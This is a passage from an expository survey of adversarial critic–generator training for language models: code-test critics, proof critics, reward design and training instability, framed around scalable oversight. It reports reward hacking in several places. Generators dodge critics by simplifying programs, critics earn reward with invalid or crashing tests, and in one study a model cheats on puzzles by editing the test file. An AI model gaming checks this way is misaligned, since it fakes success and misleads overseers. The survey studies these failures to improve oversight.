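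The critic's version used about 192,000 test runs, against 7.86 million for the fixed tests. Part of this forty-fold reduction comes from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. *RLAC* also notes that unit tests take little compute and gives the count only for completeness. The more interesting result is that so few problems were enough. However, the reported results don't include the fixed-test method on the same 2,000 problems, so it's hard to tell whether the critic made up for the missing problems or whether those problems would have added little anyway.

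The researchers also compared frozen and trained critics on code. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A better generator can also lower this share, but the trained critic's generator ended up at least as good, and the trained critic still found more errors. The frozen critic's tests also became minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator avoided detection by simplifying its programs or leaving parts out, much as the biographies had stated fewer facts.

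It is less clear how much the trained critic improved the final programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, the generator's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, gains of one problem and three problems. The generator also scored 92.1% with a trained critic when GPT-4o wrote the simulated solutions, so changing the source of the solutions lowered the score as much as freezing the critic did.

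Two papers provide related evidence that evaluators go out of date. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic advised an AI agent on how to improve its attempts at tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. On the shopping task, the agent with a frozen critic did well early on, but the agent whose critic kept learning eventually overtook it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that an evaluator updated on a model's current outputs supervised that model better than the evaluator's previous version did, and that further training on old outputs could make the evaluator worse. These results favor keeping the critic up to date, but they don't show that its reward has to be opposed to the generator's, since the critic in *No More Stale Feedback* was a helper.

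Updating the objections may sometimes be enough. Ong and colleagues used a frozen model to write tests that compare a generator's answers. On a benchmark of how well models follow users' preferences, rewriting the tests for the generator's latest answers gave a score of 77.8, compared with 46.6 for tests written once and kept. RLAC's frozen critic already wrote new objections to each output, which may help explain why it removed so many false claims from the biographies.

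### When there is nothing outside to check against

Both of RLAC's tasks had a way of checking before the critic was added. People had already written the Wikipedia articles, and the coding dataset came with tests that could screen the simulated solutions. The critic saves work by choosing which claim or input to check when there are many, but it doesn't provide a way to check it, which is what the reviewer of the tax reform lacked. *RLAC* suggests that the method should extend to stories and scientific texts. No reference work can be used to check whether a story is good. Some scientific claims can be looked up or recalculated, but a new one may need an experiment.

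Ong and colleagues tried the method on social understanding, where no such reference exists. Their four benchmarks covered a person's intentions in a video, a speaker's sentiment, whether a clip contains a humorous punchline, and the preferences a user has expressed in conversation. Qwen3.5-9B served as both generator and critic, and a frozen copy of it decided whether the clip or conversation supported the claim that the critic had attacked. Ong and colleagues call this copy a validator, but a clip contains no explicit statement of whether a remark was meant as a joke, so on most of these tasks the copy has to judge the claim rather than check it against a reference.

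The critic helped little on the three video benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For comparison, it includes a simpler method in which the frozen copy only labels each answer correct or incorrect.

| Benchmark | With a trained critic | Frozen model judges the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | +1.50 | +2.08 |
| Sentiment | +2.29 | +2.49 |
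| Humor | −1.15 | −2.67 |
| Preferences | +10.55 | +2.01 |

The critic helped a lot only with preferences. There, as Ong and colleagues point out, the conversation often states the relevant evidence explicitly, so the arbiter had something fairly definite to check against. Two methods that used no critic and scored answers against written criteria gained slightly more on the same benchmark (11.7 and 11.4 points).

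Ong and colleagues did not replicate the method exactly. They replaced DPO with another training algorithm and trained the critic on only one of the generator's answers per clip. They were also testing the method as a competitor to their own, which scored higher on all four benchmarks. With more training, the critic might have found better objections, but the frozen copy would still have had to judge whether they were right.

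## Making the critic's reward depend on valid criticism

RLAC's critics only had to point to a claim or an input, and the validator worked out the right answer. Other critics must supply more of the evidence. A critic that writes complete tests must state the correct output as well as the input, and a critic that reads proofs must explain what is wrong with a step. If such a critic is rewarded whenever the work appears to fail, it can get the same reward for a wrong objection as for a right one.

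In one problem from the Code-A1 experiments, the generator had to write a function, threeSum, that finds every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing any set twice. The generator's program did not skip repeated numbers, so for the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the target 0, it would return the set (−2, 1, 1) twice. A good test would run the program on that list and require the set to appear once. If the critic's test required it to appear twice, the faulty program would pass and every correct program would fail.

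The critic could also win more crudely, by giving the function a word where it needs a list, so that almost any program crashes, or a list so long that no program finishes within the time limit. The error rates p and f are then both close to 1, so the critic wins almost every time and the generator learns nothing.

A critic can give invalid criticism without being deceptive, because the inputs that expose bugs tend to be those whose correct output is hard to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) reports this pattern in models with no special training. When asked for a test that would break a given program, the models found more inputs that exposed bugs but more often got the expected output wrong. Without that request, their tests usually had the right output but rarely exposed bugs.

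*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that the wrong reward makes this worse. The researchers trained a test writer under different rewards and measured how often its expected outputs were correct, how often its inputs could expose the bug if paired with the correct output, and how often a test had both a correct expected output and such an input.

| What earned a reward | Correct output | Damaging input | Both |
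|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs and damaging inputs, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only tests with both | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

The first reward gave credit for correct outputs, but also for damaging inputs, whether or not the output was right. As a result, more than half of the tests would have failed a correct program. Under the stricter reward, about a third would have. The share of usable tests barely changed, so the stricter reward removed bad tests without producing more good ones.

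### The reward in Code-A1

Wang and colleagues trained a generator, which writes programs, and a critic, which writes tests, against each other on 9,688 hard Python problems. Both started from the same model, which had 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters depending on the run. In each round, the generator writes eight programs for a problem. The critic reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it, for a total of 320 tests per problem. Fixing the suite size stops the critic from submitting a single easy test, or hundreds in the hope that one will expose a bug.

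As described earlier, the validator first runs each test on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected output. A test counts as valid only if the function call runs without error, the suite doesn't already contain it, and the critic's own expected output was right. The validator discards tests that fail either of the first two conditions. The critic then receives

reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

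difficulty = ½ × (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

Validity is the share of the critic's tests that were valid as written. The old tests come from a store of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed. Adding 1 and halving keeps the difficulty between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how much validity counts.

Suppose the generator's program passes 60% of the old tests, and compare three kinds of suite that the critic might write for it.

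| Suite | Validity | New pass rate | Difficulty | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Hard, mostly invalid tests | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the good tests earn the critic the most reward for any α between 0.2 and about 0.64, which includes Wang and colleagues' choice of 0.5. When α is 0, only damage counts and the worst tests earn the most; when it is 1, tests that anyone could pass do.

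Training compares suites written for the same program, and the old pass rate adds the same 0.3 to the difficulty of all three, so it can't change their order. On a problem with no old tests, the difficulty is 1 minus the new pass rate. Once old tests exist, a given drop in the new pass rate raises the difficulty by only half as much, so validity counts for relatively more.

### What the critic and the generator gained

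Wang and colleagues compared their generators with ones trained on the tests that came with the dataset. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Parameters | Untrained | Trained on the dataset's tests | Trained against the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.72 |

The critic scored higher at every size, but only by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which removes much of the sampling noise but not the variation between training runs, so these small margins could shrink or disappear if the training were repeated. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset's tests as human-annotated, but the dataset's title describes it as synthetic, so the result may be weak evidence of how the critic compares with careful human testers.

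It seems safer to conclude that a generator can do about as well with a critic and a reference solution as with ready-made tests. This is useful where solutions are easier to get than good tests. The critic may not need to keep adapting. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of tests from the trained critic for the smallest model, the generator scored 56.75, 0.2 points less than with the live critic.

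The critic's own score was the accuracy of its tests multiplied by the share of deliberately planted bugs that its valid tests caught. The trained 3-billion-parameter critic scored 15.29, slightly above the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 14.72. Although the method is built around attacking programs, most of the improvement came from accuracy, that is, from getting the right answer more often. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 37.2%, while the share of planted bugs caught rose only from 51.3% to 53.1%.

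An accuracy of 37% also means that nearly two thirds of the largest critic's tests would wrongly fail a correct program. These errors didn't affect the generator during training because the validator used the reference solution to correct or discard the faulty tests.

Varying α on the smallest model gave results that broadly match the worked example. The critic's combined score was 7.14 with α at 0.5 and 3.94 with α at 0, below the 4.35 of a model trained only to imitate the dataset's tests. Training with α at 0 was also erratic. The critic's outputs became much more random, and Wang and colleagues think it was finding hard tests by chance. With α at 1, the critic came to produce trivial tests, which gave the generator high rewards and little to learn from.

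In another experiment, the critic wrote only the function call, and the reference solution supplied the expected output. The critic's combined score fell from 7.14 to 2.43, and its accuracy fell to 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the benchmark requires expected outputs and this critic was never trained to give them. The generator's average barely changed, falling from 56.95 to 56.59.

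This suggests that the validator's corrections protect the generator, while the validity reward teaches the critic to be right by itself. With the corrections in place, it makes little difference whether the critic knows the right output. It would matter if a developer later wanted to use the critic on problems with no reference solution, which are the problems scalable oversight is meant to address.

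### Paying only for valid damage

Code-A1 adds a reward for validity to a reward for difficulty, so a critic can make up for invalid tests with hard ones. A test with a wrong expected output still earns its difficulty reward after the validator corrects the output. Two test-writing methods presented at ICLR in 2026 instead reward difficulty only when the test is valid.

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a method in which the critic writes a set of tests and a validator discards any that the reference solution fails. The critic's main reward is the share of the generator's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. In the paper's illustration, the reference solution passes three of five tests, and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, so the critic's reward is 4/6. The two invalid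 tests add nothing to the reward, however many programs would have failed them.

Lee and colleagues use a second reward for the share of tests that are valid. Because a critic could get a perfect share by writing one trivial test, they divide the number of valid tests by the size of the set or by a chosen minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of ten, for example, a single trivial test would earn 0.1, and a set of ten with eight valid tests would earn 0.8.

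A 4-billion-parameter critic was trained on about 15,000 competition problems and then used to choose among 32 programs for each new problem, without access to a reference solution. Choosing the program that passed the most of the critic's tests raised accuracy from 8.0% to 14.9%. Using the untrained model's tests raised it to 9.8%, and using the benchmark's own thorough tests raised it to 20.3%. The critic's training therefore carried over to new problems, though they were of the same kind as the training problems.

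The generator trained against this critic solved 15.3% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for one trained on the dataset's tests. Code-A1's generators did slightly better than this kind of baseline and UTRL's did slightly worse, so training against a critic seems to work about as well as training on a dataset's tests.

UTRL also gives figures for an effect discussed earlier, in which a critic's reward falls even though the critic is no worse. The critic's main reward had levelled off at 0.626 when Lee and colleagues paused its training to train the generator. Against the improved generator, the same critic earned 0.375. Further training raised this to 0.447, and a third round added little. Judging by its choices among programs, the critic was better at the end than at the start, but its reward was much lower.

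In ATGen, the critic receives separate rewards for a correct expected output and for exposing the bug, but it can earn the second only if the output is correct. Its opponent, GPT-4o-mini, isn't trained. Li and colleagues had it write many programs and selected those that passed the critic's latest test but failed human-written tests, so the critic trained on bugs it had just missed. The critic's accuracy reached 74.4%, and 37.0% of its tests both had the right output and exposed the bug. Without the selected programs, the same training reached 71.6% and 34.0%. The untrained model scored 26.6% and 14.4%, so most of the improvement came from the reward and ordinary training.

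The incentive to produce invalid tests remained under this reward. When Li and colleagues searched harder for programs that could beat the critic, the share of damaging inputs rose by two percentage points, and accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

### When valid damage is too rare to learn from

A strict reward can leave a weak critic with too little reward to learn from. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter critic earned almost no reward for long periods when only valid, bug-exposing tests counted. They therefore started with an easier task. At first, the critic earns a reward of 1 for any test with the right expected output, unless it copied the test from the problem description. Once about 75% of its tests are right, a test must also expose a bug in a wrong program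 to earn the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic took 200 training steps to reach the 75% threshold, and a 7-billion-parameter critic took 40.

Xu and colleagues also worked out when such tests are good enough to choose between programs. Suppose there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independently sampled tests. Let e be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. For each wrong program, some share of the tests are valid and expose it, and d is the lowest of those shares. If d is larger than e, then the chance that a wrong program passes the most tests is at most

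(N − 1) × exp(−K × (d − e)² / 2)

More tests then make the choice more reliable. If e is larger than d, this isn't guaranteed, because false tests may count against the correct program more often than valid tests count against a wrong one. The bound is cautious because it allows for the wrong program passing every false test. With 16 programs and a gap of 0.3, it takes 127 tests to bring the risk below 5%. Xu and colleagues used only 16 or 32 tests, so the bound doesn't explain their results, but the choice still worked well in practice, raising the larger model's accuracy from 24.1% to 35.4% on one benchmark.

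The condition helps interpret ATGen's figures, even though they are averages over many programs. The untrained model wrote valid, bug-exposing tests 14% of the time and wrong outputs 73% of the time. After training, the figures were 37% and 26%, so useful tests outnumbered false ones. But on the third of programs with the subtlest bugs, where people would most want its help, the trained critic still raised more false alarms (33%) than useful objections (21%).

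### Checking whether the flaws in a proof exist

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language can't be run like a program. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to read such proofs, list their problems and give each proof a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the critic's reward was

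1 − |critic's score − mathematicians' score|

The critic is rewarded for agreeing with the mathematicians, so its reward isn't opposed to the generator's, and it loses as much reward for calling a good proof flawed as for calling a flawed proof good. But the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case, a critic that also gave 0.5 would earn the full reward even if it objected to a different step that was correct.

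To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate a sample of the critic's analyses, then trained a second model on these ratings to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the critic's original reward by the second model's rating. This is stricter than Code-A1's weighted sum, because a rating of 0 makes the whole reward 0, however accurate the score is. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. But the same model was used both to train the critic and to measure this improvement, so part of the rise may come from analyses that exploit the model's mistakes.

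The generator's reward was mainly the critic's score for its proof, but about a quarter depended on the generator's own assessment of that proof. If a proof deserves 0, a generator that gives it 0 and correctly explains the problem can still earn 0.24, whereas one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. Shao and colleagues added this because their generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them.

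As the proofs got harder to check, the critic and the second check also replaced the mathematicians' labels. The critic analyzed each new proof many times, and the second check examined every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the harshest analyses held up, the proof received the score they gave it. If no reported problem held up, it received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or passed them to mathematicians. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

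This procedure relies on the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and the results suggest that it worked on competition problems. Mathematicians who graded the final model's proofs gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. However, when every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof gets the label 1, and the next critic learns to approve proofs like it. The second check can remove false alarms, but it can't catch this error because it only examines flaws that the critic reported.

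### Rewarding the verdict before the advice

The critic in *Critique-RL* gives advice that a frozen generator uses to revise its answers to mathematics problems. The obvious reward is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Rewards of this kind produced critics that were either too cautious or too aggressive, and their behavior depended heavily on how much the reward penalized false alarms.

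With the plain reward, critics became cautious. They seldom turned right answers into wrong ones, but they didn't get much better at fixing wrong answers. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This made critics aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones.

To see why, suppose an objection leads the generator to repair a wrong answer 30% of the time and to spoil a right one 30% of the time. Under the plain reward, the critic should object only when the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Under the second reward, a repair adds 1 and spoiling a right answer subtracts only 0.2, so the critic gains on average by objecting whenever the chance of an error is above one in six. Neither reward gives the critic credit for knowing whether the answer is right. Under all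 the rewards of this kind that the researchers tried, critics got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones and worse at the other.

*Critique-RL* trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, it earns 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict is correct, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, a 3-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best critic whose reward depended only on the revised answers. The accuracy of the revised answers improved much less, from 46.1% to 48.6%, so the generator often couldn't make use of a correct verdict.

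The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Skipping the first stage lowered the accuracy of the verdicts to 79.7%. Keeping that stage but dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 77.7%. The pattern was stronger on a second set of problems, where accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.5% without the first stage and to 61.6% without the verdict reward and penalty. A critic that learns early on to give correct verdicts can evidently lose the skill once its reward no longer depends on them.

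A critic can give a false reason for a correct verdict, a gap that Shao and colleagues found in their own reward. Rewarding the critic for successful revisions probably helps, since an invented error is unlikely to lead the generator to the right answer. But this check isn't reliable, because a strong generator may find the real error while rereading its work, whatever the critic wrote.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful. They required the separate check because a vague critique may precede an improvement without causing it.

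They also showed that bad criticism can be worse than none. On a set of difficult science questions, the strong model answered 74.8% correctly at least once in four attempts by itself, and 77.3% with the weak model's critiques. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the figure fell to 68.2%.

### Where each method gets its truth

All of these constraints rely on something that can tell valid criticism from invalid criticism during training.

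| Method | What makes criticism valid | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | The call runs, isn't a repeat, and has the right expected output | A reference solution to each problem |
| UTRL | The reference solution passes the test | A reference solution to each problem |
| ATGen | The expected output matches the reference solution's | A reference solution and human-written tests |
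| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The reported flaws exist and justify the score | Mathematicians' scores for proofs and ratings of analyses |
| Critique-RL | The verdict on the answer is correct | The correct final answer |

These methods may still need some form of label even when researchers present them as label-free. Lee and colleagues emphasize that UTRL needs no ready-made tests, but as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out, it still depends on reference programs during training. A reference program is arguably a stronger requirement than ready-made tests, since anyone who has one already has a solution to the problem and can produce the right output for any input.

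DeepSeekMath-V2 has the weakest requirements, because nobody has to know a correct proof in advance. Mathematicians only have to judge proofs and criticisms of them, and the models eventually took over most of that work. But the method needs a field in which experts reliably agree on what counts as an error. Experts on the tax reform mentioned earlier would probably disagree about which objections were valid, and a critic trained on their ratings would learn their opinions along with their knowledge.

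A developer would have to train the critic on problems with known answers and hope that it remains honest and accurate on work that nobody can check. UTRL's results on new problems are encouraging, but those problems resembled the training problems and were no harder. ATGen's figures for subtle bugs are a reason to expect accuracy to fall as the work gets harder.

Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several generated programs might eventually replace the reference solution. This would help with mistakes that programs make independently. As with RLAC's simulated solutions, though, if most of the programs shared a mistake, such as forgetting to skip repeated numbers on threeSum, the validator would reject the test that exposes it.

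## Why opposed rewards alone make training unstable

Training can go wrong even if every objection is valid and the arbiter never makes a mistake. With a fixed set of tests, a rising score means the generator is getting better at passing those tests. When the critic is learning too, the score depends on what the critic currently looks for, which in turn depends on what the generator currently does. The two can then cycle through the same strategies as each adapts to the other. One can also become so strong that neither learns anything, and either can lose the ability to handle an opponent it has already beaten.

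### Chasing each other in circles

Suppose a biography generator gets some dates and some places wrong, and the critic can't check everything. Let x measure how far the generator's errors lean towards dates (positive) or places (negative), and let y measure the same for the critic's checks. The critic catches more errors when x and y have the same sign, so training pushes the critic to raise the product xy and the generator to lower it. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player gains by changing alone.

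Training moves each player a small step in whichever direction most improves its own score. If both move at once, with a step size of η, then

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Say the generator starts out favoring date errors and the critic starts out neutral. The critic shifts towards dates, so the generator shifts towards places. The generator overshoots the balance point because the critic is still checking dates, and then the critic follows it. With η = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 63 steps. Squaring and adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + η²), so with η = 0.1 the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The biographies never improve, because only the kind of error changes in this game.

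*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) used this game to explain why such networks are hard to train. The game has no randomness, so the spiral comes from the method of taking steps, and some changes to that method help.

If the players take turns, the critic responds to the generator's new position instead of its old one. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, which turns the spiral into a closed loop. With η = 0.1, the players' distance from the balance point varies by only about 5%, so they never reach it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that people training generative adversarial networks had long preferred taking turns, although most of the theory covered simultaneous steps.

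When the path is a loop, averaging helps because the average of all the positions visited approaches the center. Gidel and colleagues showed that the average's distance from the center shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of the same order for a wider class of games. With simultaneous steps, averaging fails because the path spirals outward too fast for the average to converge.

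Slower learning weakens the outward drift but doesn't remove the cycle. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 37% per lap. With η = 0.01, it grows by only 3%, though each lap takes ten times as many steps. Kenton and colleagues cut their learning rate to a quarter for debate training to keep the two roles stable.

Gidel and colleagues also studied extrapolation, in which each player estimates where both will be after the next step and responds to that. In the xy game, this turns the spiral inward, and with η = 0.1 the distance falls by 39% in 100 steps. On a standard image task, extrapolation and averaging together raised a score for image quality and variety from about 7.5 to 8.5.

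In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing language model against a critic that learned to tell its stories from human ones. When the critic read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the critic read summaries of plot, character and style instead, probably because it could no longer rely on length so easily.

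### When one player nearly always wins

Many of these experiments, including Code-A1, use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight attempts pass and two fail, each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

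For a pass rate of q and eight independent attempts, the chance of this is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

| Pass rate | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

The figures are the same for failure rates, so a critic that wins 99% of the time stalls the generator's training as much as one that loses 99% of the time. More attempts per group help, but slowly. With 64 attempts at a 99% pass rate, 53% of groups still provide no training signal.

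Groups with identical rewards also occur without a critic. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on mathematics with an ordinary answer checker and found that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards, though the usual training curves looked normal. Across 245 runs, the share of such groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. That figure probably overstates their effect, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy in other ways. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had identical rewards at the worst point of training.

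Opposed rewards make the problem worse because one player's success is the other's failure. If all eight of a critic's objections to a biography fail, the critic has no successful objection to learn from. It can't catch up by practice alone, so a large imbalance tends to last. An answer checker, by contrast, doesn't get stronger as the model improves, and a developer can choose easier problems.

The groups that still give a training signal can be misleading. If seven attempts pass and one fails, the failure has an advantage of −2.65, while each pass has an advantage of only 0.38. If the arbiter failed that attempt by mistake, training strongly discourages good work. Cai et al. and Damani et al. do not divide by the standard deviation, which shrinks the failure's advantage to −0.875.

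A critic can dominate by exploiting the arbiter, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' early trials by writing more. It can also dominate by finding a real flaw in every attempt. The verdicts are then right, but the generator can't learn from them which of its flawed attempts was closest to correct. Wang and colleagues warn that a strong critic's tests may be so hard that the signal vanishes, while a weak critic's trivial tests give the generator undeserved rewards.

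Training can also fail when the critic is too weak. When Cai and colleagues prevented their critic from reasoning before its verdict, it always declared a tie between the generator's answer and the expert's. Every answer then earned the same reward, so the generator stopped learning. Its accuracy on mathematics problems reached 35.9%, compared with 41.3% for the full method.

A critic can score well and still teach the generator nothing. *TraceForge* (2026) first trained a critic smaller than the generator to tell genuine reasoning from generated reasoning. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had found shortcuts. It scored well even on examples it hadn't trained on, but the generator learned nothing from it. The paper concludes that the critic must be at least as large as the generator. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) found that larger critics consistently gave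 better rewards, and that on some tasks the critic had to be substantially larger than the generator to match training with a reliable checker. These results are awkward for scalable oversight because the generator may be the strongest model available.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) describes the same problem. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the critic rejects them with near certainty. If D is the probability the critic gives to a generated image being real, the original reward produces a learning signal proportional to D, which is close to zero when the generator most needs improvement. The paper therefore recommends a different reward, whose signal is proportional to 1 − D. When D = 0.01, this signal is 99 times stronger. The generator's and critic's rewards then no longer add up to zero, so even the original method did not use strictly opposed rewards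 in practice.

### Forgetting opponents that have gone away

Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Training teaches the other to play paper. With further training, the first player switches to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and the first back to rock. Each of the six rounds produced a player that won every game against its current opponent, but the first player is back where it started and would lose every game to the paper player from the first round.

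A critic could learn to detect both padding and invented citations, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who has no single move that beats all the others. But suppose the critic learns to catch padding and the generator switches to invented citations. The generator's new answers contain no padding, so the critic gets no reward for recognizing it. Because both skills depend on the same parameters, training on citations can overwrite the critic's ability to detect padding, which lets the generator use padding successfully again.

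In a mathematics experiment by Cai and colleagues, when the critic trained only on the generator's latest answers, its reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps as the generator cycled through a fixed set of tricks. Eventually the critic declared everything a tie. Mixing older answers into the critic's training prevented this.

That result is consistent with forgetting, but it doesn't rule out simple chasing. A critic that trains against old and new answers responds to something like the generator's average behavior, and averaging also steadies the xy game, whose players have nothing to forget. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by pausing training at several points and testing whether the critic now misses tricks it used to catch, which would indicate forgetting.

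The generator can also forget. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark scores fell when they stopped running programs on tests that earlier programs had failed. They attribute this to the return of bugs the generator had learned to avoid. The change hardly affected their critic.

The players' rewards don't reliably show whether they have forgotten what they learned earlier. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the newly trained player wins every game, however much it has forgotten. Two players that change at the same rate can also keep a steady win rate without improving. A better test is to match each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent. Kenton and colleagues did this and saw no clear cycling.

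### What carries over to language models

The convergence guarantees in Gidel and colleagues require each player's loss to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could settle. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and a game between them may not have a balance point of the required kind. Extrapolation and averaging still helped with images, so the simple games seem to be useful guides, but they can't show that a particular training run will converge.

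Language models also learn from their critics differently than image generators do. Training an image generator can involve calculating how to change each pixel to improve the critic's verdict. This calculation doesn't carry over to text, which consists of separate words, so a language model usually receives only a single reward for its whole answer. This gives it less information about the critic's weaknesses to exploit, but also less to learn from, so identical rewards do more harm to training.

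Another classic failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. A network trained on handwritten digits might produce only convincing 1s. With language models, a critic that compares outputs with human work can counteract this, because it can use anything that appears too often to identify the generator's outputs. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, a story writer rewarded only by a fixed judge used an ominous tone in more than half its stories, compared with a tenth of human stories. Adding the critic brought the mix of tones much closer to the human one. A critic that only looks for flaws doesn't prevent mode collapse in this way, since a generator that always gives the same safe answer may have no flaw to find.

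Language models have the advantage of starting from trained checkpoints. Both players are competent from the first step, so the critic is less likely to reject everything at the outset. Developers can also add a penalty that grows as a model's word probabilities move away from those of the checkpoint. The xy game shows why this might help. If each player is also pulled back towards zero with strength β, each step multiplies the squared distance by

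(1 − ηβ)² + η²

With η = 0.1, the spiral turns inward once β is above about 0.05. At β = 0.1, the distance falls by 39% in 100 steps, the same as with extrapolation. But the penalty pulls the players toward a checkpoint, which is seldom the balance point. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and the penalty pulls them back there, they settle about 0.1 away from the balance point, and a stronger penalty would leave them further away. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) combines a penalty of this general kind with a form of extrapolation and proves convergence for its own game between a generator and a reward model. It leaves open how stable such training is at scale.

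In practice the penalty is often small or absent. Damani and colleagues used one for stories, because their model didn't train stably without it, but not for their two other tasks. Leaving it out is standard practice, according to He and colleagues. Staying near the checkpoint doesn't guarantee similar behavior either. In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the model could cheat by editing the test file. Without a critic, it cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength they tried. Their explanation is that a cheating answer can reuse most of the words and local patterns of an honest one, so the penalty is hardly any larger for cheating.

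### Which recent runs were stable

The clearest contrast comes from Cai and colleagues, who used one method on three tasks. Both players' rewards stayed steady on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems but oscillated on poetry, where the quality of the poems also fluctuated around a rising trend. One plausible reason is that a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct whatever the critic looks for, so the generator can settle on it. In poetry, several styles may be equally good, and the generator can move between them as the critic adapts. Cai and colleagues wonder how much of the oscillation reflects this ambiguity. The poetry model was also larger, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

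The cheating on arithmetic puzzles fits the same explanation. With the critic added, cheating rose around step 30 and then quickly fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the critic learned to recognize it as a sign of the model's work. The model could still solve the puzzle honestly, which the critic couldn't easily punish.

Training on open-ended writing isn't always unstable, however. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a generator to write artificial examples for systems that identify arguments in text. The generator's reward rose gently, rewards within groups continued to differ, and the researchers saw no obvious mode collapse in the rounds they examined. *TraceForge* also completed its five rounds of joint training, after which the generated reasoning scored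 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the genuine examples.

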